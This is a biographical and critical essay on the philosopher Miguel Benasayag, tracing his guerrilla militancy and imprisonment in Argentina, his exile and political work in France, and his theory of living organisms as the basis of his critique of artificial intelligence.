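# Miguel Benasayag: from Argentine militant to philosopher of the living and critic of algorithms

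## Medical studies, guerrilla militancy and prison in Argentina, 1953 to 1978

Miguel Benasayag (born in Buenos Aires on 4 June 1953) is an Argentine-French philosopher and psychoanalyst who also works in epistemology and neurophysiology. He has lived in France since 1978. He also directs a laboratory on organisms and artefacts at the National University of Avellaneda in Argentina, according to Raúl Zibechi's introduction to *La IA está colonizando la vida y el cerebro*, an interview that the Uruguayan weekly Brecha published in October 2026. Benasayag is best known for claiming that life differs in kind from computation. He argues that a brain is not a very complicated computer and that no amount of added complexity would turn a machine into an organism. He now uses this argument mainly to criticise artificial intelligence. Before he moved to France, he was a medical student, a member of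 an armed revolutionary organisation and a political prisoner.

### Argentina before and after the coup of 1976

Guevarism takes its name from Ernesto "Che" Guevara, the Argentine who fought in the Cuban revolution. The communist parties aligned with Moscow thought a socialist revolution had to wait for the right economic and social conditions. Guevara and the French writer Régis Debray drew on Cuba to argue that a small guerrilla force, usually in the countryside, could start fighting before those conditions existed, and that the fighting would create the political awareness and will a revolution needs. This is their theory of the *foco* ("focus").

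Copello (2025), in *Droits humains et mobilisation révolutionnaire*, describes how this idea took hold in a country already used to coups, with five between 1930 and 1966. Peronism, the mass movement around General Juan Perón, was illegal from 1955 to 1973. After an uprising in the city of Córdoba in 1969, armed groups multiplied. The two largest were the Peronist Montoneros and the Marxist Workers' Revolutionary Party. The party split in 1968, and the wing led by Mario Roberto Santucho called for armed struggle and set up a parallel military structure, the People's Revolutionary Army. The party and army together were known as the PRT-ERP. Copello puts its active membership at its height between 2,500 and 6,000, but warns that figures for clandestine groups are uncertain.

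Most of the PRT-ERP's armed operations took place in cities, although it also wanted a rural front on the Cuban model. When the Peronists won the 1973 elections, the group said it would leave the new civilian authorities alone as long as they did not repress revolutionary activists, but it kept attacking the armed forces, which it regarded as enemies of the people. Perón became president that October, and his government moved sharply to the right. He died in July 1974, and his widow, María Estela Martínez de Perón, succeeded him. The same year, the PRT-ERP opened its rural front in the northern province of Tucumán. In February 1975 the government brought the army into internal policing, and Copello dates the first large-scale military abuses from then, more than a year before the armed forces took power.

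The armed forces seized power on 24 March 1976, under General Jorge Videla, and ruled until 1983. The regime systematically used forced disappearance. Its agents seized people, held them in secret detention centres, tortured and often killed them, and denied knowing where they were. By 1977 the regime had physically destroyed the armed organisations.

### From medicine to the ERP

Benasayag studied medicine at the University of Buenos Aires, according to *Miguel Benasayag*, an author page from Herder, one of his publishers. He told Yaccar (2023), in an interview for the Argentine newspaper *Página/12*, that he went from playing in a rock group to fighting in the ERP without any break. Some of his friends joined the Montoneros, while others went into alternative theatre or left for El Bolsón, in Patagonia. He recalled that as a new medical student he would have predicted a cure for cancer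 by 2022. In his telling, people in medicine, music and guerrilla war shared a confidence that the future would be better, and they worked towards it wherever they happened to be. He told Yaccar that something had to be done and that he still stands by his choice.

Mazzeo (2023), in *Miguel Benasayag malgrado tutto*, adds that Benasayag joined the armed wing at eighteen and took part in attacks on police stations. Mazzeo gives no dates or places for the attacks. He has also written a book with Benasayag and openly admires him, so his account is best read as the story that Benasayag's circle tells. If the age is right, Benasayag joined between June 1971 and June 1972, under a military government.

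### Three arrests and a disputed date

*Miguel Benasayag*, a note from his Italian publisher, Jaca Book, mentions three arrests, a long imprisonment and torture, but dates none of them. The third arrest led to prison, and accounts of its date differ. Brecha gives 1974, while Herder says the dictatorship arrested him, which would mean March 1976 or later. Benasayag told Yaccar that he spent four and a half years in prison, which would put the arrest in March 1974, counting back from his release in September 1978.

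The best evidence for when Benasayag was captured is a French television interview from June 1978, when he was still in prison. Cristiá (2026), in *La conflagración discursiva en torno a los desaparecidos de la última dictadura*, found it in the French audiovisual archives. In it, Danièle Duport, vice-president of an association of relatives of French people missing or imprisoned in Argentina, used his case as her example. She said he had been missing for three weeks before the authorities confirmed, in March 1975, that they were holding him on a charge of distributing subversive leaflets. If so, he was captured between early February and about 10 March 1975 and held for roughly three and a half years.

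March 1975 is the preferable date unless an Argentine police or court file contradicts it. It comes from Duport's statement, which is not a court record, but she made it three years after the arrest, on behalf of an organisation that was pressing governments over individual cases and had good reason to get the dates right. The other versions date from decades later. The 1974 date may come from rounding his imprisonment to four years and subtracting that from 1978, or it may be the date of one of his earlier arrests.

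An elected government arrested Benasayag, whether in 1974 or 1975. He was already a prisoner when the dictatorship took power and kept him for another two and a half years, although the publisher's note has the dictatorship capturing him. A year before the coup, the security forces of a constitutional government held him for three weeks without acknowledging his detention, a method people associate with Videla's regime. If he was tortured in those weeks, when a prisoner was most exposed, that also happened under the constitutional government, although Mazzeo places both prison and torture under the dictatorship. The date also complicates the description of Benasayag as a fighter against the dictatorship. He joined the ERP under an earlier military regime, spent about the last two years of his militancy under an elected president, and was in prison before the next military regime began.

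Distributing leaflets is a much less serious charge than attacking police stations, but the two accounts could both be true, since the police may have had proof only of the leaflets. Duport was also appealing to a French public, and Cristiá points out that campaigners abroad tended to present the victims as innocents and leave out their political commitments. The charge was also common. Hensgen (2021), who worked in the French diplomatic archives, found a September 1977 list of some fifteen French citizens held or missing in Argentina that included "subversive leaflets" among the grounds for arrest, alongside possession of weapons and membership of a subversive movement.

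### Helping the broken

Almost everything known about Benasayag's time in prison comes from him. He told Yaccar that he was held in the Chaco, a province in the north, in a disorderly wing from which guards took prisoners out to kill them. When he learned that all the escape plans had failed, he asked himself what they were doing there, and decided that they had a great deal to do. The prisoners could protect each other, teach each other what they knew and think about life. None of this would free them or hurt the regime, but he says that only one man in his wing went mad.

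Among the prisoners who were *perros* ("dogs", slang for members of the PRT-ERP), one of Benasayag's responsibilities was to save and help those he calls the broken, whom Mazzeo identifies as comrades who had talked under torture. Mazzeo contrasts this with the Montoneros, who he says executed informers. The contrast is flattering and comes from a friend, and a single prisoner's duties do not establish what the PRT-ERP did as an organisation. Still, the two accounts agree on the task, which was in practice Benasayag's first work with people in psychological distress, some years before he had any training for it.

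Benasayag draws a lesson from this experience about living in the present. He says the prisoners made an afterwards possible by attending to what they could do that day. He admits that this was unusual at the time, when militants directed everything towards the future and had to force themselves to think otherwise. His memory of it may have become somewhat neater over forty-five years of later philosophical work.

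Two books date from closer to the events. *Malgré tout* ("In spite of everything"), Benasayag's account of prison and torture, came out in 1980, two years after his release and about five after his arrest. He later gave its title to a collective that he co-founded in France. *Parcours* (2001) is a book of conversations with the philosopher and psychoanalyst Anne Dufourmantelle. The 1980 book should carry more weight on the facts of his captivity, but the dictatorship was still in power and still held some of his fellow prisoners, so he had good reason to leave out names and operations. He no longer had that constraint in *Parcours*, but by then he was looking back as an established writer with a political philosophy to explain. In 2023 Jaca Book published the two together in Italian as *Malgrado tutto. Percorsi di vita*. The volume opens with a third, later recollection, a dialogue from July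 2022 between Benasayag and his student Teodoro Cohen.

### How he got out

Benasayag had French as well as Argentine nationality through his mother, who had left France in 1939, but he had never known France himself. Dual nationality was common among the "French" prisoners. During the football World Cup of June 1978, which Argentina hosted, a reporter for *Le Figaro* found that only two of the eight prisoners he counted had solely French nationality, and that several did not speak French. He also noted that six of the eight had been in prison since before the coup. Cristiá reads the article as an attempt to play down the problem. The relatives' association replied with a six-page letter, objecting that the supposed confessions had been obtained through torture and that some of the prisoners had been "awaiting trial" for years.

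His French nationality alone did little to help him at first. Hensgen shows that the French government wanted good relations with Videla, both for trade and because its ambassador believed that a friendly attitude would make humanitarian requests more effective. According to an internal note from March 1977, five French citizens who had disappeared were probably dead, and it would be pointless for President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing to intervene.

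That changed in December 1977, when agents of the regime abducted two French nuns in Buenos Aires, Alice Domon and Léonie Duquet, who had been helping the families of the disappeared. The agents took them to the Navy's School of Mechanics, a torture centre, and later killed them. The case caused an outcry in France. On 23 December Giscard wrote to Videla asking for the nuns' release and for the truth about all French citizens who had been abducted or had disappeared. In his reply in January, Videla revealed nothing about the nuns but said he had ordered a report on the French nationals in detention.

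The World Cup then drew public attention to the families. In May 1978 French television viewers heard about "another French team" in Argentina, made up of eleven prisoners and eleven disappeared. Bernard Stasi, a vice-president of the National Assembly, also compared the twenty-two players to the twenty-two victims. Duport named Benasayag on French television during this campaign.

Giscard wrote again on 9 August, this time about the prisoners. He told Videla that France would welcome any step to settle their situation, and that such a step would benefit cooperation between the two countries "in all fields". Within a month the French press reported that four prisoners were about to go free. Cristiá names them as Héctor Abrile, Gérard Guillemot, Robert Sánchez and Miguel Benasayag, and dates their release to September 1978.

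Hensgen and Cristiá describe a list of names raised at meeting after meeting, from which Argentina released a few people when it was useful to do so. Some accounts of Benasayag's life call this a programme for the release of French prisoners, which suggests more order than there was. Cristiá explains that pressure worked only for prisoners because their release let the junta show the world that it listened and let the French government show its voters that it protected its citizens. The junta had nothing to concede on the disappeared, most of whom were probably already dead. The abduction of the nuns therefore helped free Benasayag indirectly. It made the French cases in Argentina a matter for the French president, and Benasayag was one of the few people on the list whom the junta could still hand over.

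### The claim about Maurice Papon

In *Parcours*, Benasayag says that Maurice Papon negotiated his release as part of a deal in which Argentina bought French weapons. Papon became French budget minister in April 1978. In 1998 a French court convicted him of complicity in crimes against humanity for helping to deport Jews during the Second World War.

Papon's known dealings with the junta came too late to explain Benasayag's release. Papon visited Argentina in April 1979, seven months afterwards. The visit was a diplomatic success for Videla, as no member of a European Community government had come since the coup, and the regime gave Papon the highest grade of the Order of May. Argentina revoked the decoration in 2023 (*Argentina annuls dictatorship-era decoration given to former French minister*, Buenos Aires Times, 2023). Before leaving Paris, Papon agreed to meet the families at the airport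 and to ask about the disappeared. Cristiá cites an American intelligence document according to which Argentina agreed to free two French prisoners as a result. There is therefore some evidence linking Papon to the freeing of prisoners, but it concerns other prisoners, the year after Benasayag's release.

A deal struck in Paris in the summer of 1978 remains possible, since Papon was already in the government. Parts of the claim are also plausible. France was selling arms to the junta, and Giscard's letter of August 1978 offered better cooperation in exchange for progress on the prisoners. But the letter came from the president, and the passage that Hensgen quotes mentions neither Papon nor weapons. Cristiá, who went through the diplomatic files on the French prisoners, does not connect Papon with the releases of 1978 either. Benasayag made the claim in print more than twenty years later,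 when Papon was notorious because of his trial, and he may have conflated the 1979 visit with his own case. For now the claim rests on his word. The obvious place to look for better evidence is a file on freed detainees for the years 1975 to 1981, listed in the inventory of the French Archives diplomatiques.

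## Exile, psychoanalysis and the Malgré Tout collective in France, from 1978

Benasayag was twenty-five when he reached France in 1978. For his doctorate at the University of Paris VII, he used psychoanalysis to study how political prisoners relate to discourse in an extreme situation (*Du sujet dans les prisons politiques*, Benasayag, 1984).

Sources disagree about the field of Benasayag's doctorate. Liaudat and Benasayag (2024), in *We are witnessing a massive delegation of brain functions to machines*, say it was in psychology, while Yaccar and Parera, Chelotti and Lera (2025), in *Lo vivo es aquello que no está totalmente sobredeterminado*, say it was in psychopathology, the study of mental disorders. Psychology is the better answer because the thesis's bibliographic record lists it under that field, although psychopathology may well describe his specialism. The degree was a *thèse de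 troisième cycle*, a shorter doctorate than the French state doctorate of the time.

The medical degree is more doubtful. Liaudat and Benasayag describe him as a medical doctor who graduated from the University of Buenos Aires, but the publishers Herder and Jaca Book mention only that he studied medicine there. The publishers' account fits his age better, since the course takes about six years and he was twenty-one when the security forces captured him in early 1975. He would have had to finish it after leaving prison, which none of these biographies mentions. They also give no sign that he qualified as a psychiatrist, which in France requires a medical degree and specialist training, neither of which a psychoanalyst needs. Yaccar also reports a master's degree in biology and the neurophysiology of perception, but gives no university or date.

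### The Malgré Tout collective

Benasayag told Parera and colleagues that soon after he arrived, he and a group of comrades and artists realised that the times had changed. They had been used to making sense of everything, from private life to politics, by where they believed history was heading, and that belief had collapsed. He says that people who still wanted to be politically active avoided complexity, while researchers who accepted it had given up on activism as simplistic. The group founded Malgré Tout to combine the two. By "complexity" he means a situation more than a theory, one in which an established way of living and producing has stopped working.

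In *Il pessimismo è un lusso che i poveri non possono permettersi*, an interview for the Italian weekly supplement *la Lettura*, Sacchi (2024) dates the Malgré Tout collective to the 1980s without giving a year. Herder credits Benasayag alone with founding it. Benasayag's own account describes a group, which fits better with Relations' *Nous ne sommes pas des machines* (2017), which counts him among several initiators. The collective also works in Italy, and he coordinates its Latin American counterpart.

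Malgré Tout runs workshops called *Comprendre et agir dans la complexité* ("Understanding and acting in complexity") and is active in many of the poorer suburbs around Paris, including Corbeil-Essonnes, south of the city. Benasayag counts 107 nationalities there and says the mafia is in charge. He finds despair in Corbeil-Essonnes, but also a desire to live, for example in poetry slams. He calls the pessimism of intellectuals who announce the end of the world a luxury that his friends in the suburbs do not have.

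The collective also gives talks about children and screens. Benasayag says it refuses invitations only to inform parents and teachers, and asks for meetings that end in practical proposals. He argues that people can hear a fact, agree with it and carry on as before. He reserves the word "understanding" for an experience that changes how someone acts. Neither Sacchi nor Parera and colleagues report what changed in a school or neighbourhood after the collective's work.

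### The 1999 manifesto and counter-power

By the end of the 1990s Malgré Tout belonged to an international network that included El Mate, a Guevarist group in Argentina. Benasayag saw the network as part of a "counter-offensive" that began on 1 January 1994 with the uprising of the Zapatistas, an Indigenous movement in the Mexican state of Chiapas. In its manifesto, the Network of Alternative Resistance (1999) called on rebel groups to stop merely defending themselves and immediately create new ties and ways of organising. Some accounts name Benasayag as the author, but Sacchi's biographical note describes him as a contributor, which is more likely for a text issued by a network.

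The English version of the manifesto that irlandesa redux (2000) posted to the nettime mailing list explains why the network did not want a headquarters. On this view, capitalism imposes a single world on many different ones, so a movement that fights it everywhere under one plan copies its structure. Groups should help each other without anyone managing them all. The manifesto also rejects the desire for power because, it argues, 150 years of revolutions have shown that people can do very little in the centres of power.

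Benasayag developed this last point in *Du contre-pouvoir* ("On counter-power", 2000), written with the Argentine political writer Diego Sztulwark. He explained it in conversation with Dufourmantelle, in *In dit tegenoffensief komt het erop aan concrete projecten te ontwikkelen*, a Dutch translation of part of *Parcours*. He argues that politics and management are related but separate trades, like painting and running a museum. Politics is the activity of people who are changing how they live, while management, which most people wrongly call power, organises what they have already won.

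His main example is the women's movement. Women demanded the right to speak, then the vote and access to higher education. Each time they won, the law changed and officials had a new right to administer, with some room for manoeuvre within limits the movement had set. The gains could also become an obstacle. After the legalisation of the pill, the officials who administered that right could still threaten women who had abortions with prison, and the movement had to push beyond the justice it had already won. For Benasayag, no law or state is freedom itself. He thinks the Soviet Union went wrong when its leaders identified the state with freedom, because they could then treat anyone who opposed the state as an enemy of freedom, or as mentally ill.

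He also describes the "sad militant", an activist who sees every local problem as a symptom of the whole system. If residents start an alternative school, the sad militant tells them that they are also against capitalism and must therefore join the struggle at some factory, led by a vanguard that sees the full picture. The residents feel, rightly in his view, that someone has taken their project from them.

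One objection is that a thousand alternative schools would leave governments, armies and companies unchanged. Benasayag knows that many people think he is giving up the fight. He replies that he has not forgotten the state's power to manage and repress, but is giving up an illusion about where change comes from. Revolutionaries who take office soon discover how little they can do, and ask the people to be patient. More recently he told Yaccar that "the local is not socially small". He does accept that part of a movement can hold office, as long as everyone understands that the "engine" is outside government. He also thinks the state is needed to keep open the place of the law, which no person or party may claim to embody.

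This answers the charge that he ignores the state, but not the one about economic power. The women's movement won rights that a parliament could grant by law, but a neighbourhood group cannot tax a bank or stop a factory from moving abroad. Benasayag observes that capitalism grows stronger when people see the harm it does and feel helpless. He praises the campaign for a Tobin tax, a small tax on currency trading, and blames French Trotskyists in the European Parliament for helping to vote it down on the grounds that it would only improve capitalism. He uses the story to criticise dogmatic militants, but it also shows a difficulty with his own position, because the campaign failed when it needed votes in a central institution, and *Du contre-pouvoir* argues that such institutions should not be the goal.

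### The individual as a social product

Benasayag's politics depends on a claim about what a person is, which he set out in *Le Mythe de l'individu* ("The Myth of the Individual", 1998). He thinks that relations come first and that a particular kind of society produces the isolated individual. Modern societies assume instead that people start out as separate individuals with their own desires and then enter into relations with others.

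He still holds this view, and told Parera and colleagues that treating the individual as an atom is "a total error". He urges psychologists to stop treating mental life as something that happens inside one person. He says the supposedly universal human being of psychoanalysis is a white man from Vienna in 1890. He borrows an idea from the physicist Ernst Mach, who held that a body is made up of sensations rather than having them.

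Benasayag thinks of freedom as something people do in a shared situation, never as a private possession. The liberal rule is that my freedom ends where yours begins, but he says that it begins together with yours. The liberal rule, however, also protects people from groups, including groups of comrades, and his version leaves open what a member who disagrees is entitled to.

### Clinical work and the sad passions

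Benasayag has practised for about forty years, often with children and adolescents. He also supervises a group of psychologists in Argentina and advises care teams. Unusually for a psychoanalyst, he doubts that psychoanalysis helps. *Le symptôme contre l'existence*, a review of one of his clinical books in Le Quotidien du Médecin, presents the criticism that psychoanalysis keeps patients powerless when it should increase their capacity to act. He also objects to a medicine that tries to remove all fragility from life and could have turned the troubled writer Antonin Artaud into a perfect little counter clerk.

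The review repeats his incorrect claim that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual classifies grief as pathological after six days. The 2013 edition allows a doctor to diagnose major depression in a bereaved person after two weeks of symptoms, and the 2022 revision requires at least a year before an adult's grief counts as a disorder. Many psychiatrists criticised the two-week rule, so he could have made his point without exaggerating.

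In *Les Passions tristes* ("The Sad Passions", 2003), Benasayag and the child psychiatrist Gérard Schmit asked why so many young people were coming to them in distress. They attributed much of this distress to a change in how Western society saw the future, rather than to illness in the individual patient. Until about the 1970s, people expected the future to be better than the present, and parents and teachers could ask children to work for its sake. Now the future looks like a threat, and adults tell children to study so that they will survive it. "Sad passions" is Spinoza's term for feelings that reduce a person's power to act, and Benasayag and Schmit apply it to the mood of a whole society.

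Benasayag treats hatred as a remedy for anxiety, because a person with an enemy knows where the threat comes from and the world seems orderly again. He gave Yaccar the example of a friend who learned that a serious hip problem would leave him partly paralysed within a few years. Another friend said it was a pity there was nobody to punch. Hatred could not help the hip, but the friends could share the sadness and face the loss together.

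He reasons in a similar way about treatment. Carers of the elderly with whom he worked were worried about patients so old or disabled that they took three hours to make a cup of coffee. Benasayag pointed out that the patient spends those three hours doing something. A carer who takes over makes the coffee sooner, but leaves the patient with three empty hours and one fewer thing that he or she can do. He gives young people much the same advice. At a seminar in Milan in 2024, held by a network of rehabilitation centres for minors and young adults, he asked adults to stop terrifying the young into acquiring "useful" skills, and told the young to explore what the present offers.

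Barbetta (2016), in *Le passioni tristi di Benasayag*, thinks Benasayag deserves attention as a clinician partly because of what he has lived through, but that experience does not show that the diagnosis is right. Therapists see only people who ask for help, and more people may ask because there are more services or because they feel less ashamed. The change from promise to threat is a plausible interpretation of what Benasayag and Schmit heard in their consulting rooms. Testing it would require comparing how young people felt across several decades, including those who never saw a therapist. Benasayag made an even bolder generalisation when he told Parera and colleagues that in forty years he had never met anyone who was anxious about death, only people who were anxious about life.

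From 2003 to 2007 Benasayag also coordinated research on the methadone bus run by the medical charity Médecins du Monde. The bus brought heroin users in Paris methadone, a substitute that lets them avoid withdrawal. *Évaluation du dispositif Bus méthadone* (2000), an earlier report by the OFDT, the French public body that monitors drug use, describes the bus as one of the first French experiments of its kind.

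*Éloge du conflit* ("In Praise of Conflict", 2007), which he wrote with the philosopher Angélique del Rey, extends the argument from patients to society. Conflict, in their sense, is the permanent tension between forces that cannot be fully reconciled, within a person as well as between groups. They argue that a society that tries to get rid of conflict starts to treat whoever disturbs the peace as an enemy to remove. As an example, Benasayag told Sacchi that comfortable Europeans teach their children never to insult anyone, and accept police who shoot at people on the borders.

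### What remained of the guerrilla

In 2025 Benasayag told Parera and colleagues that the times and the ways of fighting had changed since the PRT-ERP, but that his ethical position was "exactly the same". He has given up the goal of seizing power, the idea of a vanguard and the belief that history has a direction, and he criticises the philosophers Alain Badiou and Antonio Negri for still expecting people to conform to a model. He remains hostile to capitalism and still believes that a person must take sides. In *Parcours* he still considered violent confrontation unavoidable, although no longer the main thing.

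If by ethics Benasayag means a willingness to take risks for others, his may be the same, but by his own account he now tells right from wrong differently. He says that fifty years ago the direction of history determined who was loyal and who was a traitor, whereas today people have to work it out in each situation. An ERP fighter could justify an attack by saying it would bring the revolution closer, and Benasayag no longer accepts that kind of justification.

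In 2007 Benasayag supported the farmer and activist José Bové for president, in keeping with his view that movements can use elections. He also signed a petition for the release of former members of Action Directe, a far-left armed group that carried out assassinations in the 1980s. He has defended local imams in the suburbs, including some in the Muslim Brotherhood's networks, saying they do much the same work as street priests, and he accuses the French of being fanatical about secularism.

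Benasayag's most controversial intervention came in 2010, when he signed a column in the newspaper *Libération* supporting five men on trial over shootings at police officers in Villiers-le-Bel, north of Paris. The shootings took place during the riots that followed the deaths of two teenagers, whose motorbike had collided with a police car in November 2007. The column described the police as an "occupation army" and called for its overthrow. Philippe Bilger, a senior public prosecutor, replied that it aimed "at nothing less than to legitimize attempted murder". Benasayag was more guarded in 2024, when he told Sacchi that he found both the revolt of the poor and the repression by the rich understandable, but warned that people should be careful about justifying violence.

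## From research on perception to a theory of the living, 1990s to 2018

While treating patients and building up Malgré Tout, Benasayag also researched perception at the Pitié-Salpêtrière, a Paris hospital that specialises in diseases of the nervous system. He worked there with the Chilean biologist and philosopher Francisco Varela (1946–2001). Talking to Parera and colleagues, he connected this work with the loss of faith in history that had led him to co-found the collective. Biologists were describing how order could arise from disorder without anything directing it, which gave him a new way to think about the world.

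Benasayag gives few dates for this research. In *The machine of the world* (2024), an interview with the Catholic magazine Traces, he said he had begun it thirty years earlier, which would be about 1994. Liaudat and Benasayag mention more than fifteen years of work on cochlear implants, electronic devices that give profoundly deaf people a sensation of sound by stimulating the auditory nerve. Benasayag told the French medical journal Pratiques (2017) that he studied the implants with Varela. If these figures are right, Varela died before the work was half finished. All of this comes from interviews with Benasayag.

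He still holds the view of perception he formed in these years. He points out that when a needle pricks a finger, the pain is not shaped like a needle. The brain responds to a stimulus by forming its own image rather than copying what is outside.

### Emergence, autopoiesis and the break with Varela

Emergence occurs when a whole shows a pattern that none of its parts contains or plans. For example, a flock of starlings turns together although no bird leads it. Researchers in the 1990s also studied emergence with small robots, because several machines that follow simple rules can produce group behaviour that nobody programmed. Benasayag worked with such robots and says he was as fascinated as everyone else by what artificial intelligence could do.

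Varela was best known for autopoiesis, or self-production, a theory of what makes something alive that he developed with his teacher Humberto Maturana. On their account, a living system is a network of processes that produces the parts that keep the network going. In a cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than itself. Maturana and Varela also held that a living system is "operationally closed", meaning that outside events can set off a change in it, but its own organisation determines what the change will be.

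Benasayag found autopoiesis fertile but came to think that it left out heredity. He also feared that theories of emergence, together with molecular biology, were turning into a new form of mechanism, in which life is whatever happens when enough simple parts interact, so that the right program could be alive. He says that Varela in this way made room for the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, whose *L'Homme neuronal* ("Neuronal Man", 1983) he reads as denying any distinction between the mental and the neural and treating the brain as a computer. He broke with both and began to ask what is singular about living things.

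Benasayag is right that the definition omits heredity, but Maturana and Varela left it out on purpose. They reasoned that something has to exist as a living unit before it can reproduce, and a mule is alive although it is sterile. Benasayag's complaint is easier to understand given his view that an organism takes part in life through its relationships and by belonging to a long-lasting species. A definition that starts from a single self-maintaining cell barely addresses either.

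The charge that Varela opened the door to the computer model is much weaker, since he was one of that model's leading critics. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which he wrote with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, rejects the idea that thinking consists of processing symbols that stand for a ready-made world. It argues that a mind takes shape as a body acts in its surroundings. Benasayag's lesson about the needle belongs to the same school. He grants that Varela never became a complete mechanist but attributes this to Varela's Buddhist practice, even though the theory itself already pointed away from the computer model.

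The description of Changeux is also too simple. Changeux wanted to explain mental life through neurons, but he also argued that experience helps select which connections between neurons survive. That is close to Benasayag's claim that experience sculpts the brain. Benasayag made a better objection when he told Relations that Changeux explains the whole by one of its parts. He says the biologist Richard Dawkins does the same with the gene.

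### Organisms, aggregates and what lies between

Benasayag worked out his alternative in four books. *Organismes et artefacts* ("Organisms and artefacts", 2010) already has the central opposition in its title. *Fabriquer le vivant ?* ("Manufacturing the living?", 2012) is a dispute with the biologist Pierre-Henri Gouyon, who, according to Benasayag, held that DNA is only a code and could therefore run on another material. *Cerveau augmenté, homme diminué* ("Augmented brain, diminished man", 2016) applies the argument to the brain. *La Singularité du vivant* ("The singularity of the living", 2017) sets out the general theory. Its title is a response to the "technological singularity", the moment when machines are supposed to overtake human beings. The publisher's description, on the bookseller SIDE's page *La singularité du vivant*, presents the book as a reply to the claim that "everything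 is information".

The theory starts from Immanuel Kant's observation in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) that the parts of an organism exist for and through one another. A heart keeps the lungs alive and depends on them, and neither can be understood apart from the body. Benasayag concludes that the whole comes before its organs. An embryo is one living thing from the start, and its heart and lungs form within it. An aggregate, by contrast, is put together from existing parts, and someone can always add another. Benasayag considers a machine an aggregate however many modules it has.

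Mazzeo (2021), in *Miguel Benasayag, La singolarità del vivente*, a review of the Italian edition of the 2017 book, describes a diagram that Benasayag calls the *Mamotreto*, roughly "the great unwieldy thing". It has three regions:

- The biological field, in the middle, contains living things in constant interaction. Each part of an organism obeys its own internal logic and also works according to the organism it belongs to. The organism stays itself by losing and replacing its material.
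- Aggregates, at the bottom, include stones, tools, computers and robots. They last only as long as they keep their material parts.
- Mixed entities, at the top, include language, the economy, cities and technology as a whole. They gain and lose elements as organisms do, but they cannot keep going unless living beings take them up.

Mixed entities matter most for his later work. A language, for example, has no intentions, yet it changes over centuries and shapes the people who speak it. Benasayag thinks technology is similar, so he can deny that machines are alive and still hold that they may come to dominate life.

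Some of the criteria that separate these regions are weak. A candle flame and a whirlpool also keep their form while their matter changes, but neither is alive. Most neurons in the human cortex last a lifetime, although their molecules are replaced. According to Mazzeo, Benasayag also says that feedback exists in machines and physical processes but not in the biological field. Biologists find feedback throughout the body, for example in the control of temperature and blood sugar. The claim that the whole comes first is easier to defend because it does not depend on these details.

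Benasayag argues against comparing the brain to a computer. He told Relations that a computer's components stay the same whatever program it runs, whereas everything a person thinks, feels or does changes the anatomy of the brain. He compares a memory to the groove that running water leaves in a stone. He also argues that thinking is the activity of a living body in a particular place, with attachments and a long history, rather than of the brain alone.

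The groove illustrates well why software and hardware are hard to separate in a brain, but it distinguishes brains from machines less clearly than he wants. Storing data also changes the physical state of a memory chip, and training an artificial neural network changes the strengths of its connections, much as the water deepens the groove. His argument about the body is harder to answer this way because it concerns what thinking is for and who does it.

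He developed that argument with the game of go. After a computer beat a champion, he told a neuroscience meeting in Nice that a lift also raises more weight than a man, but nobody thinks it has replaced him. In his view, the machine had not won, because it had never played. He argued that playing requires a desire to play, and that only a being with limits, one that can lose something, has desires. Colleagues kindly replied that they would have to model meaning too.

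Pratiques also includes his example of "Robert", whose brain researchers copy into a machine that can go on learning about the world and his family. Benasayag thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Robert is now in the machine or in the ageing body, because the question treats him as information. On his account, Robert remains the same person over time because he has a memory that belongs to his body and that selects, alters and forgets. A device that stored everything would have a different kind of memory, and a treatment that deleted his painful memories would turn him into something patched together.

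A functionalist, who defines the mind by what it does, would reply that a machine could also select and forget. Benasayag has no experiment that would settle the matter. He admitted to Traces that a difference in kind is "very difficult to affirm scientifically" when science deals only with what can be measured, and that opponents call him a vitalist, someone who believes in a special life force. He rejects the label. His position is best understood as a philosophical argument about how to describe organisms, which draws its examples from biology.

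Benasayag has misremembered when he made this argument. He told Parera and colleagues that he published the Spanish edition, *La singularidad de lo vivo*, once ChatGPT had made the question urgent for everyone. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the French original was due in October 2017, and Liaudat and Benasayag date the Spanish edition to 2020. ChatGPT did change his audience, and he says that an Argentine trade union federation, artists and cancer specialists in Milan contacted him afterwards to ask what was left for them to do.

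### Delegation and recycling

*Cerveau augmenté, homme diminué* adds a claim about how machines affect the people who use them. Benasayag begins with evolution, in which species delegate functions to one another, as dogs and humans did while evolving together. People also delegate functions to their tools, and the brain areas that used to perform those functions then become free for another use, a step he calls recycling.

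He counts three great delegations in human history. The first was speech. Someone who is told about a hole ahead can know it is there without falling in, so knowledge can travel without experience. The second, writing, moved knowledge further from the body. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that people who rely on writing will lose their memory. Benasayag thinks Socrates described delegation correctly, but that humans learned to tame writing. Poets, for example, use written words to convey what writing cannot hold. The third delegation is to algorithms.

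Speech and writing also took many local forms. People in Asia and the Caribbean needed to say different things, so languages and scripts multiplied. Digital technology, by contrast, cuts the world into separate units in the same way everywhere. It has also spread in about forty years, whereas writing had five thousand. Benasayag concludes that the brain has had no time to recycle the freed areas, which waste away like an unused muscle. He adds that this atrophy is reversible if people act.

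Some of his historical claims are doubtful. He told Parera and colleagues that the world's original writing systems all appeared within about a century of each other, without contact. Egyptian and Mesopotamian writing began at around the same time, but the earliest known Chinese writing is about two thousand years younger. He also estimated that speech took over 40 to 50% of the relevant functions, while acknowledging that no study exists. He is inconsistent about which areas writing recycled. He told Traces that they had served memory, but three months later he told Liaudat that they had served to read signs in nature.

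A more serious problem is that he conflates how fast a culture changes with how fast a brain does. Writing took millennia to spread, but a child learns to read in a few years. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene also uses the word "recycling", for what happens in each brain that learns to read. If a brain can find a new use for an area within one childhood, forty years is not obviously too short. A culture may need centuries to invent something like poetry, so Benasayag's argument is more convincing as a claim about culture than about neurons.

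### The taxi drivers of Paris and London

Benasayag's main evidence for atrophy is a study of taxi drivers, which he has described in several ways. In Pratiques in 2017, he said that he had looked at other laboratories' work, and that the brain areas that map time and space atrophy in drivers who always use GPS. In May 2024 he told Liaudat that "we" had studied two groups of new drivers, one in Paris who started work with GPS and one in London who started without it. After three years, he said, these brain areas were poorly developed in the Paris group but not in the London group. In October 2025 he told Parera and colleagues that his team had been pioneers, and that the study had been repeated 120 times and had always found atrophy.

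Searches of the web and PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, found no published study that fits this description. The searches were limited and could have missed a paper in a small journal or an unpublished project. Benasayag gives no title, journal, co-author or number of drivers, so nobody can check the result.

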